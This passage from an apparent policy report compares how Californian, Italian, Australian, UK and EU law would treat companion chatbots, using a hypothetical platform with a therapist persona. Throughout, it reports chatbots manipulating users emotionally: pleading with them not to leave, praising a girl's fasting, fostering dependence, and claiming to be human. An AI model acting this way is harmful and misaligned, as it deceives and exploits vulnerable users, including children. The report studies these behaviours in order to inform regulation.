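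### Whether psychological harm belongs in these laws

California's legislators deliberately kept SB 53 narrow. In its findings, they describe tracking serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies. Computing power is a reasonable guide to whether a model might help someone build a weapon. Reports under the law go to an emergency-services agency, which is well placed to deal with a cyberattack but not to judge whether a lonely user relies too much on a chatbot's persona.

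The threshold would also cover the wrong models. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. That puts Qwen3-32B, the least safe model in *CompanionSafe*, at roughly 7 × 10²⁴ training operations, below even the EU's threshold. Adding emotional dependence to a frontier law would therefore bring more scrutiny to some of the safest models and none to many less safe ones. Grok's results in the suicide test show that large models can be unsafe too.

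One argument for a wider law is the scale of the possible harm. SB 53 covers harm only from a single incident, but psychological harm from a chatbot would be spread across many people over many months. When a laboratory makes its main assistant warmer, it changes hundreds of millions of conversations at once, so even a rare effect could reach many people. The change also affects companies that pay to use the model, and they may be unable to undo it.

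Uncertainty about how common the harm is supports this case as much as it weakens it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators risk writing bad rules if they act early and acting after the damage if they wait. The report favors making companies disclose what they know so that legislators can decide later. That reasoning applies well to emotional reliance, because the companies hold chat records and usage data that outside researchers lack.

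A fairly modest disclosure rule might require developers of the largest assistants to publish how they test for emotional reliance, what they found and how many users show signs of it. It would not limit how warm an assistant can be or ban companionship, so a widower who talks to one every evening could continue to do so. But if each company chose its own definition of reliance, the figures could be reassuring but of little value. A regulator would therefore have to set a common measure, and researchers have not yet agreed on one.

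Pressure to amend these laws has mostly come from concerns other than companion chatbots. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, but only for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 also requires a yearly review of its definitions of frontier developers and frontier models, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

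California has passed separate legislation for companion chatbots. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires independent child-safety audits of chatbot operators, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

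## Data-protection and online-safety law in Italy, Australia and the United Kingdom

Italy's data-protection authority blocked Replika in February 2023 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, before any law dealt with companion chatbots. Australia and the United Kingdom have since covered companion services through laws on harmful online material. These laws concern the data a service holds and the content it produces, so they apply to the example platform whatever the size of its model. They have dealt much less with users' attachment to chatbots, although Australia and the UK are now moving to address it.

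### Italy's case against Replika

Replika's maker, Luka, is American, but the GDPR also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, first conducted a review that pointed to risks for minors, according to PYMNTS. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The order effectively blocked Replika there, because a chatbot has to process a message to answer it. The GDPR gives the Garante no power to ban a chatbot for what it says. The Garante suspended the order that June, on condition that Luka improve its privacy notice and age checks.

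The final decision came in April 2025, with a fine of €5 million. The Garante found three kinds of breach, all as of the day of the 2023 order:

- **Legal basis.** The GDPR requires a company to have a recognised ground, such as consent or the need to fulfil a contract, for each use of personal data. Luka had not identified the grounds for what it did with users' data.
- **Notice to users.** Luka's privacy policy was inadequate in several respects.
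- **Age checks.** Luka said that it excluded minors, but it had no way of checking a user's age, either at registration or afterwards.

The last breach, failing to keep children out, is the least obvious fit for a data law. According to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, Luka breached the duties to collect no more data than necessary and to build data protection into a product's design. A company that means to exclude children has no reason to store what they confide, so if it fails to keep them out, it collects more data than it needs.

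Luka had introduced an age check by 2025, but the Garante ran technical tests and still found several weaknesses. It therefore ordered Luka to bring its data processing into line with the GDPR. Because an appeal was pending when the Garante announced the fine, it could not publish the full order as an extra penalty.

The Garante opened a second inquiry, into the language model behind Replika. It asked Luka what kinds of personal data the company had used, how it had assessed the risks of developing and training the model, and whether it had made the data anonymous or replaced names with codes. This inquiry could matter more than the fine, because changing a trained model is much harder than rewriting a privacy notice.

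None of the three breaches concerned anything Replika had said to a user. Luka could have corrected all of them and kept the daily rewards, relationship levels and paid intimacy that Rauh and colleagues later recorded. But the Garante did not have to prove injury, whereas the American families would have had to at trial. It could also act first and investigate afterwards, and it blocked Replika 26 months before it fined Luka.

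On the example platform, the Garante could examine the lasting memory, which the frontier-model laws do not cover. The operator would need a legal ground for keeping a teenager's conversations with Dr Mira, and a ground for training on them if the 5 billion tokens of fine-tuning text included users' chats. The platform's minimum age is 13, but children in Italy cannot consent to an online service's use of their data until they are 14, so an operator relying on consent would need a parent's agreement for 13-year-olds. If the operator had sound legal grounds, a clear notice and a working age check, however, the GDPR would give the Garante little basis for objecting to a persona that pleads with users to stay.

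### Australia's notices to four companies

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began by sending legal notices on 16 October 2025 to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. It required each company to explain how it had protected children between July and September that year. A company that failed to answer risked a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day, according to eSafety.

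These notices differ mainly in speed from the orders the US Federal Trade Commission issued a month earlier. eSafety published its findings in March 2026, five months after sending the notices. It found that none of the four companies had a robust age check, and that they relied on app-store ratings or on users stating their own age.

| Service | Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Had dedicated safety staff or moderators | Change after the notice |
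|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Yes | Yes | Added age assurance in Australia and ended chat for under-18s |
| Chai | No | Yes | Ended free access to chat |
| Nomi | No | No | Promised further age assurance |
| Chub AI | No | No | Blocked users in Australia |

eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* also give details that outside testers could not have obtained. Chub AI did not look for self-harm in users' messages at all. Nomi suspended people for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate child sexual abuse material, which eSafety considered an inadequate response to illegal conduct. Chub AI and Nomi had not tested all their models by deliberately trying to make them misbehave.

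Some of the figures could mislead. Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm worldwide in the three months, against 28 at Chai and two at Nomi, but it has far more users. The count also covers only reports of material that broke a company's own terms of service. Chub AI had no such breaches to count because its terms did not specifically prohibit promoting self-harm. A company with lax terms and no moderators will look safer on this measure than one that takes reports seriously.

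The effect of the notices is also hard to determine. Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for minors 13 days after receiving its notice, but the change applied worldwide, and several families had already sued. The age checks for Australian users and Chub AI's departure are easier to attribute to eSafety. Chai's subscription requirement is a weak substitute for an age check, since a 15-year-old with access to a payment card can subscribe.

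eSafety also surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. Only 8% had ever used an AI companion, or about 200,000 children nationally, and 5% had used Character.AI. But 79% had used either a companion or an assistant, and just over half of those had done so for what eSafety calls companion-type purposes, such as discussing their feelings or asking for advice about a situation. This category is broad, because it includes questions about physical health. Even so, a rule covering only companion apps would miss most of the Australian children who take personal matters to a chatbot.

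### The Australian codes

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes, which took effect on 9 March 2026, cover AI chatbots in general. They aim to keep under-18s away from pornography, high-impact violence, and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. In July 2024, eSafety directed industry bodies to draft the codes. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* describes them as legally enforceable.

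According to eSafety, a companion service can comply either by stopping its chatbot from generating sexually explicit and similar material for anyone, or by allowing the material and using age assurance to keep children away from it. An operator that does not want to offer sexual role-play can therefore avoid checking every adult's age, provided its filters work. The service must also provide crisis and mental-health information.

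Reuters reviewed 50 AI products shortly before the deadline and found that 30 had taken no apparent steps to comply and nine had introduced or announced age assurance, according to *Australia Turns Its AI Crackdown on the Gatekeepers* (2026). In response, eSafety warned that it could also act against the app stores and search engines through which people find these services.

eSafety first decides that a service has broken a code, then directs the company to comply by a certain date. A company that ignores the direction risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. In May 2026, eSafety issued a direction concerning a generative AI service that it classified as "high impact" with the highest risk profile. It found that the service had let people generate and view pornography without an appropriate age check (eSafety, 2026).

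eSafety's early enforcement concentrated on "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. Three of them had left the Australian market by 26 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued statement confirming three AI powered nudifying services withdrew* (2026). That month eSafety issued another direction under the same code, with a deadline of 16 July and the provider's name withheld. These cases show that the age-check duty is enforceable, but they are a poor guide to how eSafety would treat a companion. A nudify service produces little except forbidden images, whereas most of what a companion says is harmless.

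The example platform would have to deal with its romantic personas first, because eSafety's definition of pornography includes high-impact sexual text, even without images. The operator could filter such text for everyone or check the ages of users who want it. Material that encourages behaviour associated with an eating disorder is also restricted, and Dr Mira's praise for a girl who has stopped eating arguably does that in context. The codes would not stop a persona from sending 40 affectionate notifications a day.

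### Australia's new duty of care

On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which goes further than the codes. Online services, including AI chatbots, will have to reduce foreseeable risks before anyone is harmed. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that platforms must assess their risks in writing every year and flag major design changes that create new harms. *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) adds that companies must consider potentially addictive features, and that people harmed by a breach will be able to take legal action themselves.

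On 28 October, the House of Representatives accepted an amendment from the independent MP Kate Chaney that added chatbot conduct to the bill's list of harms if it simulates emotional intimacy and fosters a child's dependence "in place of human relationships", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had earlier spoken of people who call a chatbot their best friend. Telecompaper notes that children could still use chatbots.

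Under that wording, a regulator would have to show both simulated affection and dependence that displaces other people. On the example platform, the operator could reply that a lonely 14-year-old had few friends before she started using Dr Mira, and existing research could not settle the point. The wording would be easier to enforce if eSafety could rely on the chatbot's design, such as a persona that tells a child it understands her better than her friends do.

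ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the US ambassador said the Act's vaguely defined harms and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The complaint about vagueness has some merit for companion chatbots, because an operator cannot easily tell in advance when warmth starts to foster dependence. It is a much weaker objection to the duty to assess risks, which leaves operators free to choose what their personas say.

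### Which chatbots the UK's Act covers

Parliament designed the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 for social networks, search engines and pornography sites, so a companion chatbot can fall outside it if the chatbot answers only from its own model and no other users see its messages.

In an open letter of November 2024, which DataGuidance reproduces, Ofcom said that the UK's Online Safety Act covers services where people create chatbots and submit them to a library for others to use. The text those chatbots produce counts as "user-generated content".

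Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* cites section 55(4)(a) to explain why replies written by a model count as a user's content. Under that section, a user's content includes what software or an automated tool generates when the user applies it. The law firm reads this as a test of who applies the tool, regardless of who controls it. On the example platform, the writer of Dr Mira has applied the operator's model to produce a psychotherapist character, so the Act treats Dr Mira's replies much as it treats a person's posts. Ofcom's letter is guidance, and a court could read the section more narrowly.

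In the United States, an operator would like a court to treat Dr Mira's words as a user's content, to gain the protection of section 230. In the UK, treating them that way requires the operator to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to protect children from harmful material such as content that promotes eating disorders.

Whether the UK's Online Safety Act covers a companion chatbot has little to do with how dangerous it is. A companion that looks up cinema times on several websites may be covered as a search service, while the same companion without that function may not be. Ofcom describes the Act's pornography duty as covering images, video or audio, so a one-to-one companion that writes explicit role-play could fall outside a duty that would apply if it sent pictures. In Australia, explicit text would be enough to bring the companion under the rules.

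The gap in the Act's coverage may be smaller in practice than its text suggests. In DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), its response to a national consultation, the UK government says that the Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most. However, the services it doesn't cover are likely to include small apps built around a single private companion, where a child may have the fewest other people watching.

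### Ofcom's investigations

Ofcom opened two investigations into AI services in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. One was into X, over sexualised images people had made with its chatbot, Grok. The other was into whether Novi, the company behind the companion site Joi.com, did enough to keep children from pornography.

The Grok case exposed the Act's limits. Ofcom could investigate X because users share posts there, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* quotes an Ofcom statement that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are "not generally in scope". Ofcom's powers over the same image therefore depended on whether the model produced it on a service where users share posts.

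The Novi case shows that Ofcom can use the pornography duty against a companion service. If Ofcom succeeds, the result would be better age checks, which would not help adults or children on non-sexual companion apps. Ofcom has also studied companionship more broadly and published a discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), in November. The paper creates no duties, and only Parliament and ministers can extend the Act.

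### The UK's plans to close the gap

In March 2026 ministers proposed a power to bring uncovered AI services into the Act. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, explained that some generative AI services were not regulated because they drew only on their own model and did not let users share the results. The power would let the government make regulations requiring these services to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from criminal use of the service.

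Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records objections to the proposal from Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on children's online safety. She said the clause was too broad in form, because it did not define a chatbot, and too narrow in substance, because it covered only illegal content and left out other harm to children. She also pointed out that families have nowhere to go for help, because Ofcom has no duty to handle individual complaints and the police have no human perpetrator to pursue.

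The power became law with the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April, but it has no effect on any chatbot until ministers use it. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use it. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government has promised regulations later that year (DCMS, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). Until then, a one-to-one companion that fits none of the Act's categories remains outside it.

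Even after the change, the new duties will cover only illegal content, so they would not apply to a companion merely for keeping a 13-year-old talking until three in the morning. They would apply to the worst replies in the simulated crisis conversations, because illegal content includes encouraging suicide.

The government has announced other measures for children that address that problem more directly. Its July response says that under-18s will lose access to chatbots that mainly offer sexual content, and that other chatbots will be barred from offering them sexual role-play. All chatbots in scope will have to impose regular breaks on under-18s. In the consultation, 80% of respondents to the full questionnaire saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, although consultation respondents are rarely representative of the public.

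The government has not yet decided how long or how frequent the breaks should be, and it plans to exempt customer-service and business chatbots. It intends to introduce the remaining regulations by July 2027. The wording of the break announcement may matter as much as the length of the break. If the operator of the example platform lets Dr Mira announce the break in character, the message could include a hint that she has something important to say afterwards. Such hints were the most effective way of keeping people talking in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

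Dr Mira might also fall under the UK's medical regulator, which can act against chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental-health condition. The test depends on declared purpose, so the operator would again say that its platform is entertainment. But Dr Mira tells users that she is a psychotherapist, and it is unclear whether a claim made by a user-written persona counts as the operator's own.

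### What each regulator can order

| | Italy: GDPR | Australia: codes and notices | UK: Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the service | The Garante can halt the processing of users' data, which has the same effect | eSafety has threatened action against app stores and search engines | Ofcom can ask a court to order a block |
| Largest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | A$49.5 million for disobeying a direction | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
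| Demand information | Yes | Yes, and eSafety can publish summaries of the answers | Yes |
| Require age checks | Through an order to comply with the GDPR | Yes, unless the service prevents the restricted material | Yes, for pornography and some other material harmful to children |

The fixed amounts matter most for a business the size of the example platform. Ten per cent of its $40 million revenue is $4 million, but the British maximum would be £18 million, more than half its annual revenue. The Italian maximum would be similar. At ABC News's exchange rate, A$49.5 million is about $33 million, or four-fifths of the platform's revenue. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and Luka's €5 million fine was a quarter of the fixed amount the GDPR allows.

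Australia's new Act may be less severe for small companies than the government's first proposal. The government proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million ($72 million), and the Greens negotiated a change to 5% of global revenue. This greatly raises the maximum for Meta or Google. For the example platform, 5% is $2 million, so the change would cut its maximum penalty by 97% if the Act sets no fixed amount alongside the percentage.

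Age checks are the remedy that all three countries share, and how well they work depends on the method. The UK government cites a survey by the charity Internet Matters in which 32% of children admitted to bypassing an age check. The most common way was to give a false date of birth, which 13% of those aged 9 to 16 had done. Facial estimation or an identity document would stop many of these children, but the risk to adults' privacy is unusually high on a companion service, because the operator could end up holding a person's identity document alongside their most private conversations. The Garante, which faulted Luka for collecting data without good reason, would presumably want the operator to delete the document once it had confirmed the user's age.

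A small operator can also leave the market. Suppose 2% of the example platform's users live in Australia and bring in 2% of its revenue, or $800,000 a year. If age assurance, better filters and a yearly risk assessment cost more than that, the operator would make more money by blocking the country, as Chub AI did. Australian teenagers would lose easy access to Dr Mira, though some would get round the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Australian adults would lose their personas too, and the operator would have no reason to make the service safer for users elsewhere.

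## The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the chatbot itself as a product, whereas data-protection and online-safety laws regulate what a service stores and what its users see. The Act prohibits a few practices, requires providers of high-risk systems to pass checks before selling them, requires that chatbot users be told they are talking to an AI, and leaves most other AI systems alone. The example platform clearly has to make this disclosure. Whether it also engages in a prohibited practice or counts as high-risk depends on how regulators interpret provisions that do not mention companions.

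### Who is responsible for the chatbot

The Act's rules for finished products apply to AI systems. This term includes chatbots that write their replies with a language model but excludes programs that send fixed replies according to simple rules.

Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain that a company also becomes a provider if it modifies another company's system, for instance with new training data, and releases the result under its own name. The operator of the example platform is therefore the provider of its chatbot, even if it has no office in Europe. The one-third test for fine-tuning does not change this, because it determines who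 is responsible for the model rather than the system.

The developer of the open-weight model does not have to tell Dr Mira's users that she is software, because the transparency rules apply to finished systems. The operator would still have to follow those rules if it released its platform under an open-source licence, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover prohibited practices, high-risk systems or transparency duties.

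The Act calls anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority a deployer, but it excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who writes a persona for fun therefore has no deployer duties, while someone who regularly earns money from personas would count as a professional. Many cases will be less clear because some apps reward the makers of popular characters with in-app currency, as Rauh and colleagues found on Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot. Even a professional persona writer would have few transparency duties, because those for deployers mainly concern deepfakes, emotion recognition and text published to inform the public. The operator remains responsible for what Dr Mira tells a user about herself.

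### When manipulation is illegal

Two provisions of Article 5 could prohibit a companion chatbot. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator would have to show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. It would also have to show that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

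Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. It does not require a manipulative technique. As under Article 5(1)(a), the system must have the objective or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

Pleading with users to stay is an obvious candidate for prohibition under Article 5(1)(a). When Rauh and colleagues messaged that they would unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. A regulator could argue that this was deceptive because software claimed a feeling to keep a customer. Proving harm would be much harder. The delays in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment were too short to count as significant harm, and it is unknown whether repeated delays would add up to significant harm. The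 operator could also argue that a model does not plead "purposefully" if it learned to do so from novels.

The girl who told Dr Mira that she had stopped eating would make a stronger case under Article 5(1)(b), because she is 16 and starvation is a significant harm. *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, an explainer from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, quotes a similar example from the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices. In that example, a therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities exploits their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products or nudge them towards harmful behaviour. The institute expects the same reasoning to cover a chatbot that exploits young people.

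The operator would reply that the girl had decided to fast before she mentioned it, and that Dr Mira would have praised an adult in the same words. If so, the persona neither changed the girl's behaviour nor exploited her age. The regulator could answer that the praise helped her continue, and that the Act covers effects as well as aims. It could also cite the Commission's view that providers must not release systems "reasonably likely to behave" in a prohibited way. Juneja and Lomidze used a simple simulation to test Replika and found replies much like Dr Mira's, so an operator that had never tested for such replies would find it hard to argue that they were unforeseeable.

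Loneliness is not on the Act's list of vulnerabilities. A 35-year-old man might be in good health when he joins the example platform but depend on a persona a year later. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* calls such weaknesses "emergent vulnerabilities", because they develop through the conversations, and argues that they fit poorly with laws that assume fixed categories. Article 5(1)(a) could still protect this man, but only if a regulator proved that the system used a manipulative or deceptive technique.

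The European Commission has not proposed widening these two provisions. In May 2026 it published its first yearly review of the Act's lists, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*. It concluded that Article 5 may already prohibit the most harmful companions, therapy chatbots and addictive designs, but it did not name any product that had breached the article.

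In 2026, lawmakers added one new prohibition, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate material of people who have not consented, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban matters for companion apps that generate pictures, because a user could base a persona on a classmate and ask for a nude image.

### Emotion recognition and high-risk status

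Short of a ban, high-risk status would change the operator's work far more than any other part of the Act. The operator would have to set up a risk-management system, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show before launch that it had met these requirements. It would have to look for foreseeable harms, such as Dr Mira's praise for fasting, rather than wait for a family to report one. Some of these duties are awkward to apply to intimate conversations. For example, users would lose privacy if human oversight meant that staff read their chats.

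Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Companionship is not among them, so most companion chatbots are not high-risk. The main exception may be chatbots that use emotion recognition, which the Act defines as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as face or voice data.

If a user of the example platform types that she can't stop crying and Dr Mira comforts her, the chatbot has inferred her mood from her words, which are not biometric data. If the operator added voice calls, and software concluded from her tone that she was sad when she said she was fine, that would be emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) accept that companions with voice or video calls could become high-risk in this way. The passage cites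 Annex III's point on biometric categorisation, apparently by mistake, since emotion recognition has its own point.

Knox and colleagues had raised this reading in 2025 but doubted it. They argued that the surrounding provisions mainly concern remote, widespread sorting of people by their faces or other biometric data, which risks bias and discrimination, while companions pose different risks. The Commission's draft examples weaken that objection. One is a smartwatch that infers the wearer's mood from their voice and heart rate and suggests how to feel better. The Commission considers it high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result. A companion that did the same during a call would be hard to distinguish from it.

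The outcome would still depend on what the operator intended the system to do. Some voice models take in sound directly and may respond to a trembling voice without a separate component that labels emotions. An operator could say it never meant such a model to infer feelings, but this would not be very convincing if its advertisements promised a companion who can hear when you are sad. The operator could also convert speech to text, discard the recording and give the model only the words. The persona would then seem somewhat less sensitive, but the operator would avoid all the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

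That possibility shows that this test is only loosely connected to the harm. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues that the debate puts too much weight on recognising emotion and too little on "emulated empathy", in which a chatbot acts as if it cares and encourages users to confide in it. The warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial fit that argument, since their warmth did not depend on analysing anyone's voice.

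Biometric rules also affect age assurance and emotion recognition. According to the draft guidelines, software that estimates a user's age from their face is not high-risk, because age is not one of the sensitive characteristics that the Act protects. The operator would only have to tell users that the check was taking place. The Act prohibits emotion recognition in schools and workplaces except for medical or safety reasons, so a school could not give pupils a voice companion that inferred their moods to keep them interested.

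The Commission expects to adopt the final version of these guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

### When a companion is a medical device

The AI Act can also treat a chatbot as high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Under EU medical-device law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease, including mental illness. Software for "life-style and well-being purposes" is not a medical device.

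The boundary between treatment and well-being is unclear in practice. The Future of Life Institute notes that a medical device for managing depression may consist of mood questionnaires, exercises and videos that patients use alone, and a well-being app can contain all of these. Authorities judge the maker's intent by its instructions, advertisements and other statements. Replika promises better mental well-being, so it is not regulated as a medical device, but the same app would probably need medical approval if it promised to treat depression.

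A user of the example platform described Dr Mira as a psychotherapist, so the operator could argue that it never gave her a medical purpose. This argument would be weaker if the operator had listed her in a section of the app called "Therapists" or used her in an advertisement for people with anxiety. A device can also have non-medical purposes, so it would not help the operator that most of its personas are pirates and vampires. An entertainment platform that never promotes its therapist personas would probably remain outside medical-device law, even if many users rely on them.

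### Whether to add companions to the high-risk list

During the European Commission's review, one EU country asked whether therapy chatbots that are not medical devices should be classified as high-risk. Several organisations and individuals raised the same question about companion chatbots in a public consultation, which drew 547 responses on the high-risk rules. The Commission decided to monitor both kinds of product and collect more evidence. It also suggested that the duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI might reduce some of the risks.

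Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, criticises this outcome, describing therapy chatbots as a category with documented deaths in Europe that still falls outside the high-risk rules. His complaint has some force, because an operator can currently offer emotional support to people in distress without testing how its chatbot responds. Simulated crisis conversations have found serious failures in such responses.

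The Commission's caution also has a legal basis. The Commission can add a use to Annex III on its own only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Companionship does not fit easily into any of them. Adding a ninth area would require new legislation, and the Commission does not have to review the list of areas until August 2028. EU lawmakers could also regulate companion chatbots in a separate law, such as the proposed KIDS Act.

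The evidence behind the review was also limited. The Commission examined 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, in a database that relies mostly on media coverage. The news may cover a suicide but won't cover a teenager who slowly gives up her friends for a persona, so the lack of such incidents in the database is weak evidence that they are rare. The trials and surveys of companion users don't settle how common they are either.

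The definition of the new category would matter as much as the decision to add it. A category based on declared purpose would miss Dr Mira, because the example platform calls itself entertainment. Including every chatbot that can sustain a relationship would cover her, but it would also impose the full set of high-risk duties on a small app with one harmless persona. The broader category would be easier to justify with lighter duties, such as testing how chatbots reply to users in crisis and reporting serious incidents.

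### Telling users that they are talking to AI

Of the Act's provisions, Article 50 most clearly covers companions. It requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction. The Commission's July guidelines name AI companions among the systems covered.

A provider does not have to tell people that they are talking to an AI if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission reads this exception narrowly. It wants "almost no doubt left", and it does not accept that people recognise a chatbot just because they know chatbots exist. If a service is open to the public and its likely users include children or other vulnerable people, the provider cannot rely on the exception. The example platform accepts 13-year-olds, so it has to tell everyone.

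The Commission exempts computer-controlled characters in video games only if the game is single-player and it is clear that no other human can take part. An operator might compare its personas to these characters, as Character Technologies did in its free-speech defence. Linky would not meet the Commission's condition, because Rauh and colleagues could not always tell whether a message came from an AI character or another human.

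The notice must be easy to see and understand, and suitable for children if they are likely to use the service. A sentence in the terms of use or a statement that a website's services "use AI" is not enough. The Commission also wants a chatbot to disclose that it is AI whenever a user asks about its nature or seems confused.

This affects how personas work. Garcia alleged that characters on Character.AI insisted they were real people. On the example platform, a user could write into Dr Mira's description that she is human and must never admit otherwise. The operator's standing instructions would have to override that line. Because models don't always follow instructions, the operator might also need an output filter that detects when a user asks whether the character is human and checks the reply. A user who enjoys the fiction would find the disclosure irritating, but the operator could answer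 the question in a short notice outside the character's messages without spoiling the story.

The Commission considers one prominent notice before the first conversation enough for most chatbots. For riskier uses, it considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary", and it gives AI companions as an example because people may become attached to them or dependent on them. It does not say how often reminders should appear, but it warns that people stop noticing banners they see too often. An operator that repeated the same notice every five minutes would therefore not necessarily comply better than one that repeated it every hour.

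An operator could challenge this reading because Article 50 requires the information no later than the first interaction and does not mention repeating it. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could decide that one clear notice satisfies the law. The Commission would answer that the law is meant partly to prevent people from relying too heavily on AI, and that someone months into a relationship with a chatbot may have stopped thinking about a notice from the first day.

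Reminders that a chatbot is an AI may do little about attachment, even if courts accept them. The Replika user in Knox and colleagues' paper who feared for his companion already knew what he was talking to, having written, "I know this is an AI". Disclosure is more useful when a user believes that a human therapist is reading their messages and so does not look for one.

Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. This may be difficult for a companion platform because one way to mark text is to build a statistical pattern into the choice of words, and a one-line message contains too few words for a reliable pattern. The Commission exempts content that people consume immediately and nobody stores, if marking it is not technically feasible. The example platform keeps a lasting memory of each user, so its chats may not qualify.

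### Dates, fines and enforcement

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and delayed its requirements for high-risk AI systems. According to *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the delay gives time to prepare technical standards and support for companies.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
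| Telling users that they are talking to AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk duties for a voice companion that infers users' emotions begin in a year. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their providers significantly change the design, which gives operators a reason to launch early. Medical-device law applies in the meantime, so the provider of a chatbot that promises to treat depression cannot wait until 2028 to get medical approval.

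The maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices, it is €35 million or 7%. For small and medium-sized companies, the fixed amount or the percentage applies, whichever is lower. If the operator of the example platform has fewer than 250 employees, it could pay at most $1.2 million for failing to tell users that they are talking to an AI and $2.8 million for illegal manipulation. Both amounts are well below the €5 million that Luka was fined under data-protection law. Authorities can also order the operator to change the chatbot or withdraw it from the market, which would probably worry the operator more than the fine.

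The authority that enforces the Act depends partly on who built the base model. The EU's AI Office supervises chatbots that run on their provider's own general-purpose model, as Grok's companions do. National market surveillance authorities supervise most others, including the example platform, and can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. In May 2026 EU countries were still designating these authorities, and the Commission noted that regulators had little practical experience with the prohibitions. The national authorities' enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Until regulators and courts decide cases about companions, operators have to rely largely on the Commission's guidelines.

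Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority. If a father found that the chatbot Dr Mira had told his son it was human, he could send a screenshot, and the authority might need little more to establish a breach of Article 50. If he believed the chatbot had manipulated his son into giving up his friends, he would need months of chats, evidence of serious harm, and some way of showing what the boy would have done without it.

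## The EU KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act proposals

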